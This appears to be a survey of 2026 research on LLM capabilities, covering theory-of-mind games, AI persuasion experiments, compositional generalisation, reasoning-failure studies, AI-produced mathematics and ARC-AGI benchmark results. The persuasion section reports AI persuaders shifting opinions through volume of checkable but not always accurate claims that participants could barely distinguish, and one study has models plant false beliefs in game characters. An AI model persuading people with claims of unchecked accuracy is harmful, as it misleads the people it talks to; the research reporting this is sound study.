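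In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) used a text game to test 28 LLMs, up to the Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4 generation. Characters put objects into containers, move them, and leave or enter the room. At the end, one character must name what is in a container, and a right answer earns a point for that character's team. Before that, the LLM player can give up half a point to tell someone the contents or ask about them, or can pass without losing anything. Suppose a teammate sees an apple put into a bag and then leaves the room, and somebody replaces the apple with a ball. If the teammate has to answer, the player should tell them about the ball.

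The models had trouble when they were the ones who lacked knowledge. If the player leaves while others stay behind, the contents may have changed, so the player should ask. Ackerman tested some of the better models more closely, without letting them write out their reasoning. They chose correctly 89% of the time when the choice depended on whether a teammate knew the contents, but only 53% when it depended on whether they knew the contents themselves. Guessing would give 50%. When given a list of who knew what, they got 92% on their own knowledge, so they could follow the rules. A similar group of models answered the classic question about a teammate's false belief correctly 99.7% of the time.

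Letting the models write out their reasoning removed most of the difficulty, and several recent ones reached the human level on every task. That level is based on just ten people, recruited through AI alignment groups, whom Ackerman used only to check that the game was playable. The models without written reasoning seem to have tracked beliefs to some extent, since their scores fell when characters' beliefs changed more often, but not consistently when the story merely contained more events.

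Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the usual test by asking six models and 40 people to plant a belief rather than infer one. For example, the player must make Liam think that a coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby, without talking to him. One solution is to let him see the machine in the kitchen, send him out and then move it to the lobby. When the goal involved a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded 80% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 48% of the time, with people in between.

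However, people's success rate on these goals varied less than GPT-5's when the setting changed, for instance from a hotel to a military base. The standard deviation was about two percentage points for people and four for GPT-5. This may mean GPT-5 relied more on familiar associations. The comparison isn't exact, because people dragged objects around a screen while the models worked in text. The characters also went wherever they were told, unlike real people.

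Predicting an opponent is harder when the opponent adapts. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with 251 people in two repeated games against a computer. In rock-paper-scissors, the simplest opponent did not model the player. A more sophisticated one predicted the player's next move and chose the move that beats it, and the most sophisticated also allowed for the player doing the same. As opponents became more sophisticated, people scored slightly worse and GPT-5 scored better. GPT-5 outscored people at every level.

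In the other game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1 did much worse until it was prompted to predict the employer's choice before each move, which raised it to the human level and showed that it had an ability the ordinary prompt hadn't brought out.

The conditions of both games favoured the models. People had three or four seconds for each choice, and in rock-paper-scissors they faced three opponents in a row, while each model run faced only one. The opponents were also algorithms with fixed rules, so a player could win by predicting a sequence of moves without thinking of the opponent as having a mind. Still, Ackerman, Slater and Sohail all used tasks that a model could not pass by repeating a memorised story such as Sam's popcorn. On such tasks, the best models of 2025 and early 2026 did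 about as well as ordinary participants or better.

### Persuasion

A good salesperson seems to need theory of mind, so persuasion looks like a natural test of it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, run at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. AI systems and people tried to persuade 6,923 members of the public in 18,978 text conversations. In most conversations, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

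| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them received coaching in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

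Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders was no longer detectable. No effect on new donations was detectable after about four and a half months.

AI's lead seems to have come mainly from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell which persuaders had made false claims.

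None of this requires much insight into the listener. The researchers had prompted the models to persuade by giving information, which a detailed leaflet can also do, whoever reads it. Tying with coached debaters at equal length does show considerable skill in choosing arguments and answering objections, but the models may have either worked out what each person believed or just used points that work on most people. Comparing arguments tailored to one listener with untailored ones helps to distinguish these explanations. An earlier study by Hackenburg and other researchers, published in *Science* in 2025, did this and found that tailoring added very little.

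## Reasoning by rules and recombining known parts

Someone who learns that "to dax" means to hop on one leg can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice, then walk". The instruction is new to them, but they know its parts and how the parts combine. Systematic generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of parts learned separately. It matters for reasoning as much as for language, because a rule such as "if A then B" is useful only if it works for any A and B, including pairs that have never come up together.

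### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain this ability:

1. Human thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts consist of reusable parts, as sentences do, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged. The two thoughts about John and Mary have the same parts in different roles.
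3. A neural network works by associating one pattern of activity with another. Nothing in its design guarantees that a network capable of the first thought is also capable of the second.
4. A network that did have reusable parts, and processes that respond to their arrangement, would just be a symbol system running on unusual hardware.

Neural networks therefore either fail to explain systematic thought or explain it only by imitating a symbolic system.

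The third premise is that a network's design doesn't guarantee it will learn both thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn knew that a network could learn both if it trained on both, but they objected that it could just as easily learn only one, whereas people never seem to. One reply is that training might lead networks to learn both even though their design doesn't guarantee it. Researchers spent thirty years testing this on small networks, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) describes the evidence as inconclusive.

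### Learning to jump twice

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built a cleaner test called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump around right" means turn right and jump, four times. They trained recurrent networks on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. These networks process a sentence one word at a time and were then the standard design for machine translation.

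| Commands kept out of training | Best network's score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Every combination containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Commands needing more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Every combination containing "jump" | 1.2% |

In the "jump" test, the training data included "jump" by itself many times, along with commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice". The best network still failed on almost 99% of the commands that combined "jump" with other words. "Turn left" was easier because many other training commands, such as "walk left", also involve turning left.

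Adding a few examples of "jump" in combination to the training data didn't fix the problem. The score rose to 38.3% with 8 examples and 88.4% with 32. Someone who has grasped the rule for "twice" doesn't need 32 examples to apply it to a new verb. One network also carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on the shorter command "jump right and turn left".

The test was harsh in that these networks were trained only on SCAN, which gave them little evidence that "jump" was the same kind of word as "walk", whereas a person who hears a new verb already knows thousands of others. Lake and Baroni acknowledged this, and *Jump to better conclusions* argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. The network's design also mattered. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports much better results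 from a network that processes a word's role separately from its meaning. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks also did better, but their errors followed no pattern suggesting they had learned a rule.

LLMs soon solved SCAN. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI model 14 examples and prompted it to break each command into simpler ones and solve those in order. The model scored at least 99% on every version of the test. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, it scored only about 16% on the longer commands. But it had trained on a vast amount of English and code, so it had almost certainly seen the word "jump" before.

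In 2023, Lake and Baroni returned to the question in *Nature* with a test that used only invented words. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples, in which "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", and then interpreted new combinations. They got 80.7% right. The researchers also trained a small transformer on a long series of such languages. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so the transformer could not rely on memorising them and had to learn how to combine words. It scored 82.4% and made some of the same mistakes as people.

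This result weakens the case against neural networks considerably, because it came from a standard transformer with no built-in symbols. The method also cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test to below 1%, but the network still failed on action sequences longer than those it had practised. Fodor and Pylyshyn could correctly reply that the training, rather than the design, made the network systematic, though people's systematic habits may also come partly from practice. People also got nearly a fifth of the answers wrong, so they performed less well than the argument's first premise suggests.

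### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Another limit comes from a transformer's fixed number of layers, and better training data would not remove it. A longer input gives the network more to process in parallel but no more sequential steps.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone reads out a long list of swaps. Following the ball seems to require going through the swaps in order. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰, the class of problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, if the layers can get wider as the input grows and each unit can check whether enough of its inputs are on. If a widely believed but unproven conjecture is right, the cup problem is outside TC⁰, and no transformer can solve it in one pass for lists of every length.

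Written steps remove this limit. The model can write where the ball is after each swap, so the next step needs only that position and one more swap. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), transformers that can write a polynomial number of steps solve exactly the class of problems called P, which are the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps. A polynomial number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. With no limit on the steps, a transformer can simulate any computer program.

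These theorems concern what a model could do with some setting of its weights, which training may never find. They also don't explain every failure. Multiplying two long numbers is inside TC⁰, so a model's failure to get the product right in one pass can't be due to its depth alone. People face a similar limit, since most can multiply two four-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

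In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player first moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disc, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

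M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle needs 7 moves with three discs, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. The rule stays simple even when the solution is very long, so the puzzle is a good test of whether a model can keep following a rule.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on this and three other puzzles. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight discs. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning does not generalise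 beyond a certain complexity.

The best-known reply came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he says Claude Opus mostly wrote, made three main objections:

- **Output limits.** At about 10 tokens a move, the solution for 13 discs needs roughly 82,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000. Some models also stopped early and explained that they wanted to keep the answer short.
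- **Unsolvable puzzles.** In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, it has no solution, but the researchers had counted these cases as failures.
- **The form of the answer.** When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, the models nearly always got it right, although he ran only a few trials.

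The objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct. Apple's revised paper leaves out River Crossing with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 discs, but the collapse still occurs on the remaining puzzles. A solution for eight discs takes only about 2,550 tokens, and in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which used up to eight discs, no answer was cut short. In Apple's experiments, the first wrong move with eight discs typically came at around move 40 of 255. Shortening the answer could explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move near the beginning. The models also failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes just 11 moves.

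The programs are weaker evidence than Lawsen suggests. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so a model can write the program from memory. Doing so shows that the model has the rule in some form, but not that it can apply the rule 255 times in a row. But Apple's researchers reported no human scores, and a person dictating 255 moves without discs to look at would probably make a mistake too.

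### Small errors that add up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, instead attribute the collapse to small errors in attention that add up over a long text. In their account, attention picks up a little of the wrong information at each step, and the model outputs a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold.

Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate, r, and the other reflects how many wrong tokens compete with the right one. When the second number is 2, the formula simplifies to

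accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with a model that makes independent slips, each equally likely at every step. Here r is 0.0001, and the rate of independent slips is set so that the two agree at 100 steps.

| Steps | Independent slips | Errors that add up |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

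Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so each successive row is like adding one disc. Accuracy in the last column falls from 98% to 22% over two discs, which looks like a sudden collapse even though the noise rate stays the same.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they numbered the discs at random so that a memorised solution would be useless, and gave the models an explicit rule for every move. Accuracy still collapsed, following the predicted curve. On ordinary addition, the formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at all, but it did once the prompt made the model follow one fixed method. In multiplication, labelling each digit with its place value raised Flash's accuracy above Pro's with an ordinary prompt.

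The labelling result is good evidence that the models lose track of which digit is which, since the labels add no new knowledge of arithmetic. The curve's fit is weaker evidence for the exact mechanism, because a version with uncorrelated errors fitted about as well. Even if this explanation is right, the models did not follow the rule reliably enough for a long task, and they did not catch their own errors. A conventional program is as accurate on move 200 as on move 2, and a careful person checks the position now and then.

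### Failures in the 2026 review

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, February 2026) reviews hundreds of studies and distinguishes three kinds of failure: fundamental failures, which come from a model's design or training and affect many tasks; limitations in particular fields; and failures of robustness, where a harmless change to a question changes the answer.

The reversal curse is a clear example of a fundamental failure in language models. A model that learned "A is B" in training often can't answer a question that starts from B. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Next-token training explains this well, because a sentence that mentions A first teaches the network to predict B from A but not A from B. The model can easily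 answer in either direction when the sentence is in its context window, so the weakness is in recall rather than logic.

A model may know who directed a film and where that director was born, yet fail when asked where the film's director was born. Writing out the steps helps, as the theory of chain of thought suggests. Models also miscount objects and letters, partly because they process text as tokens rather than individual letters, and they make more mistakes in multiplication as the numbers get longer. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question or changing the names in a maths problem can lower their scores.

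GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 came out nine months after the review, so it can't show which of these failures they still have. Most of its evidence is from models of 2023 to 2025. The strongest evidence of a remaining failure concerns long, exact procedures done without tools. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, and still reports that performance collapses sharply as solutions get longer. The reversal curse probably persists for obscure facts, because developers still train models to predict text from left to right, although they can add reversed sentences to the data. Errors in counting and arithmetic matter less in practice now that models can run code.

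Peiyang Song told Live Science, in *Not how you build a digital mind*, that scaling alone is unlikely to fix every failure. In the same article, Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute dismissed chain of thought as next-token prediction in disguise. That describes how the model produces its output but doesn't settle how good the reasoning is. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that predicting one token after another can, in principle, solve any problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

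### Research mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that models can reason. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% that September. Between the two scores, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected many faulty problems and cut the set from 50 to 43, but these changes can't account for a rise of more than 90 points.

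Models can solve such problems and still lose track of the moves in a children's puzzle, partly because the two tasks allow different numbers of mistakes. One wrong move spoils a Tower of Hanoi solution, whereas a model working on a theorem can drop a failed approach and try another. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success and a checker can recognise a correct proof, 60 attempts will produce at least one correct proof about 95% of the time.

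Open problems are a better test than benchmarks because a model can't have memorised a proof that doesn't exist, but someone has to check that no proof exists. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed.

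OpenAI made a far larger claim a year later, on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that a typical result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis and a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so dividing 372 groups by 4,000 problems does not give the model's success rate.

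Many of the manuscripts come with machine-checked proofs in Lean, which leave little room for logical gaps, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Other manuscripts have no such proof. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes a company representative, via the website Retraction Watch, as saying that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification.

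Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. These numbers cover only the errors that OpenAI found in its own checks, so they are a poor guide to how many remain. When these reports appeared in October, mathematicians had not confirmed the most famous claims, nor had they confirmed the model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI had announced in September. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find that solution and that formalising and checking it took another 17.

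Checking the rest will be slow, partly because the model's writing is hard to follow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A Lean proof can establish that such a result is correct, but mathematicians also want to know why it is true, so they can use the idea elsewhere.

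## Solving unfamiliar problems and modelling how things work

An LLM that works on an open problem in mathematics has trained on a large share of published mathematics. A person with no such preparation can usually work out within minutes what the buttons on an unfamiliar gadget do. Researchers test machines for this ability with puzzles and games designed to be unfamiliar. They also examine whether a system that predicts something well has worked out what causes it.

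### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can give a program skill through enough hand-written knowledge or practice. One of his examples was OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2. It beat the world champions after playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of games, but players who weren't champions found ways to beat it within days of OpenAI opening it to the public.

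Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. It depends on three quantities:

- Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system already contains before it starts on the task.
- Experience is how much relevant information it takes in while learning.
- Difficulty of generalisation is how much of the solution goes beyond what the learning material demonstrates.

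For a system that reaches a chosen level of skill, the relationship is roughly

efficiency = difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience)

and intelligence is the average over many tasks. Suppose two systems learn a board game equally well, and its difficulty is 0.6. One starts with 0.1 of the solution and takes in another 0.2, so its efficiency is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The other starts with 0.5 and takes in 0.7, which gives 0.5. They have the same skill, but the first learned it four times as efficiently. Sample efficiency, the skill gained per unit of experience, leaves out the prior knowledge.

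Chollet measures all three quantities by the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Nobody can calculate that length in general, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring systems.

### A grid puzzle

Chollet published the paper with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle requires only knowledge that nearly everyone has from early childhood, such as that one shape can be inside another. Each also has its own rule and comes with only a handful of examples. This design limits how much a solver can rely on prior knowledge and experience, and makes generalisation hard.

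In one public puzzle, the first example looks like this, with G for green, Y for yellow and a dot for black:

```
. . . . . .         . . . . . .
. . G . . .         . . G . . .
. G . G . .         . G Y G . .
. . G . G .   -->   . . G Y G .
. . . G . .         . . . G . .
. . . . . .         . . . . . .
```

The rule that fits every example is to fill the areas that green completely encloses with yellow. In one example, two black cells turn yellow, and each has a green cell on its left and another on its right, so that example also fits a simpler rule of filling any black cell between two green ones. Other examples rule this out because they contain larger yellow areas, with cells that don't touch green, and a green outline with a gap, whose inside stays black. The solver has to find the rule, then apply it to a larger grid and get every cell right.

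### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept this format but made the rules more complicated. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how they work. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so reflexes don't matter. The prompt tells a model to win the game, but not how to play or what counts as winning. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

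One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to work out what the keys do, where to go and how the guards and patrols behave. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, describes how Astra played it with a harness that let it run code. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added rules for combat, a model of how the patrols moved, and a program that compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

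The score for a level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a small bonus for beating the human figure, which is roughly the median for people who completed the level. If people need 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.50%. A system would score about the same by completing only the easy first level of four of the 55 test games, as efficiently as a person. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, under the original scoring rule, which gave slightly different results.

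### Human results, AI results and costs

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Typical human time | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Average person's score | 64% | 60% | 48% |
| Early AI score | 20% (2020) | 24% (2025) | 0.50% (March 2026) |
| Best AI score, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC Prize often reports that people can solve 100% of the tasks, meaning that at least some people solved each task, not that everyone can solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-3 game, and the designers kept a game if at least two of those people completed every level. On ARC-AGI-2, too, different people solved different puzzles, according to AI Engineer's notes on a talk by ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt.

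The average human scores in the table come from separate studies. Solim LeGris and colleagues measured the 64% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles in 2024, and ARC Prize reported the 60%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the 48% from records of people playing the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official AI scores. The best models now score well above the average person on all three versions.

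The early AI scores in the table for ARC-AGI-1 and 2 are from competition winners. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations. The leading method in 2024 was test-time training, which briefly trains a network on each puzzle's examples before it answers. This method reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper attributes the later gains mainly to reasoning models and notes that LLMs without written reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

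The cost of solving the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles has fallen quickly. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 75% on them in December 2024 at $200 a puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro reached the same score eleven months later at $0.49 a puzzle, according to the forum comment *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle.

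Running a model on the games still costs much more than paying people to play them. Astra's best run in September cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 if they completed it.

### The gap between 62.7% and 99.9%

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, on the same private games. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can carry notes between turns, but the harness discards the hidden reasoning behind them. In the version that OpenAI examined in July, the harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. The adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses older material when the conversation gets long.

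A person playing under the standard conditions would forget their own thoughts after every move and have to rely on notes. OpenAI found that keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, with a sixth of the output. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. This suggests that in the standard harness Astra mostly lacked a reliable memory of what it had worked out, rather than the ability to work it out.

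Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that researchers object to the adapter because it depends on proprietary software that rivals can't use. This matters when comparing companies, so it is misleading to compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. It matters less when comparing Astra with people, who kept their memories throughout the test. Burnell and colleagues expect that testing a model apart from the rest of its system will become impractical anyway, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work.

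Duke University researchers used three of the public games to build a harness that contains advice about the games. With it, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one other game but zero on another. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report them and their cost.

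Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November 2026 scores of 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100.00% for GPT-6.2. The table's score for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches its adapter score, so the November results are probably not from the standard harness either.

Astra at maximum effort in the adapter used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people even when they won. But the count leaves out everything a model does between moves, so a model can try out a plan in its reasoning without lowering its score. The count also leaves out training. In Chollet's formula, prior knowledge counts against a system, and an LLM starts each game with far more of it than the game supplies. Astra needed less experience of each new game than people did, but this does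 not make it more intelligent than them by Chollet's definition.

### General ability or training for the test

ARC Prize keeps its test puzzles private, which prevents a model from memorising the answers but not from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check, repeating this millions of times. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that something like this has probably happened with the first two versions of the test, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it quotes Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning on a puzzle in which numbers stood for colours. The model used ARC's own colour code, although the prompt never mentioned ARC or explained which number meant which colour.

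The game results show signs of the same thing. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, almost four times the previous record, and ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness, where it roughly tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

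Skill at the older puzzles doesn't reliably carry over to the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. This gap would be surprising if all three versions measured one general ability, although differences in memory between turns may explain part of it.

Even so, practice alone can't produce a score near 100% on the private games. The designers built them to differ from the public ones, and rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 tries. A model that has practised on thousands of other games still has to learn the rules of a new one from its own moves. The best models of late 2026 can therefore learn small, unfamiliar games very well.

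Their ability to do the same outside such games is much less certain. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize itself does not claim that Astra is AGI. A new kind of test would provide better evidence if researchers used it before developers could train for it. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 but only 38.3% on the easier, public ARC-AGI-3 games, even when it kept its reasoning. A similar drop in today's top models' scores on the next format would suggest that much of their success came from training for the test.

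### What a world model is

A player has to know what each move will do to plan several moves ahead. A world model is an internal representation of how something works that lets a system predict what will happen when conditions change. A commuter who has memorised a route can name every turn on it, but needs something more like a map to get around a closed street. Developers also use "world model" for networks that generate video or simulated surroundings, whether or not those networks can make such predictions.

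In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer trained on directions for taxi rides in New York. It gave valid directions almost every time. But when they reconstructed the street map that its answers implied, they found streets that don't exist, some of them crossing over others. When they closed 1% of the streets and required detours, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

### Three levels of causal question

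The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question about cause and effect: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Suppose half of all headaches are severe. People take a certain pill for 80% of severe headaches and 20% of mild ones, and these are the shares that clear up within an hour:

| Headache | With the pill | Without the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 30% |
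| Mild | 90% | 70% |

Answering an association question means using one observation to predict another. Of the headaches for which people took the pill, 58% cleared up (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%), compared with 62% of the others. Someone who didn't know how severe the headaches were would correctly predict slightly worse results for people who took the pill.

An intervention question is about what would happen if someone changed something. If everybody took the pill, 70% of headaches would clear up, and if nobody did, 50% would. So the pill helps considerably, provided severity is the only thing that affects both who takes it and who recovers.

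A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Ann had a severe headache, took the pill and recovered. From the table, we can tell only that the chance she would have recovered without it is between 0 and 60%. If the pill never prevents a recovery, the chance is 60%, because 30 of every 50 people who recover with it would also have recovered without it. But that assumption is about how the pill works, and recovery rates alone can't establish it.

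During pretraining, a network learns by association, since it only observes text and never changes anything. However, people write about experiments and explain causes, so an LLM can learn what people have already worked out about the effects of interventions. An agent playing an unfamiliar game has to discover these effects itself by acting and observing what happens.

### Orbits without gravity

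Kepler described the paths of the planets well enough to predict them decades before Newton explained them. According to Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also applies to falling apples and spacecraft, which Kepler's rules for planets don't cover.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained a transformer on millions of simulated solar systems to predict planets' next positions from their earlier ones. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. The researchers then trained it further, on a small number of examples, to output the force on each planet.

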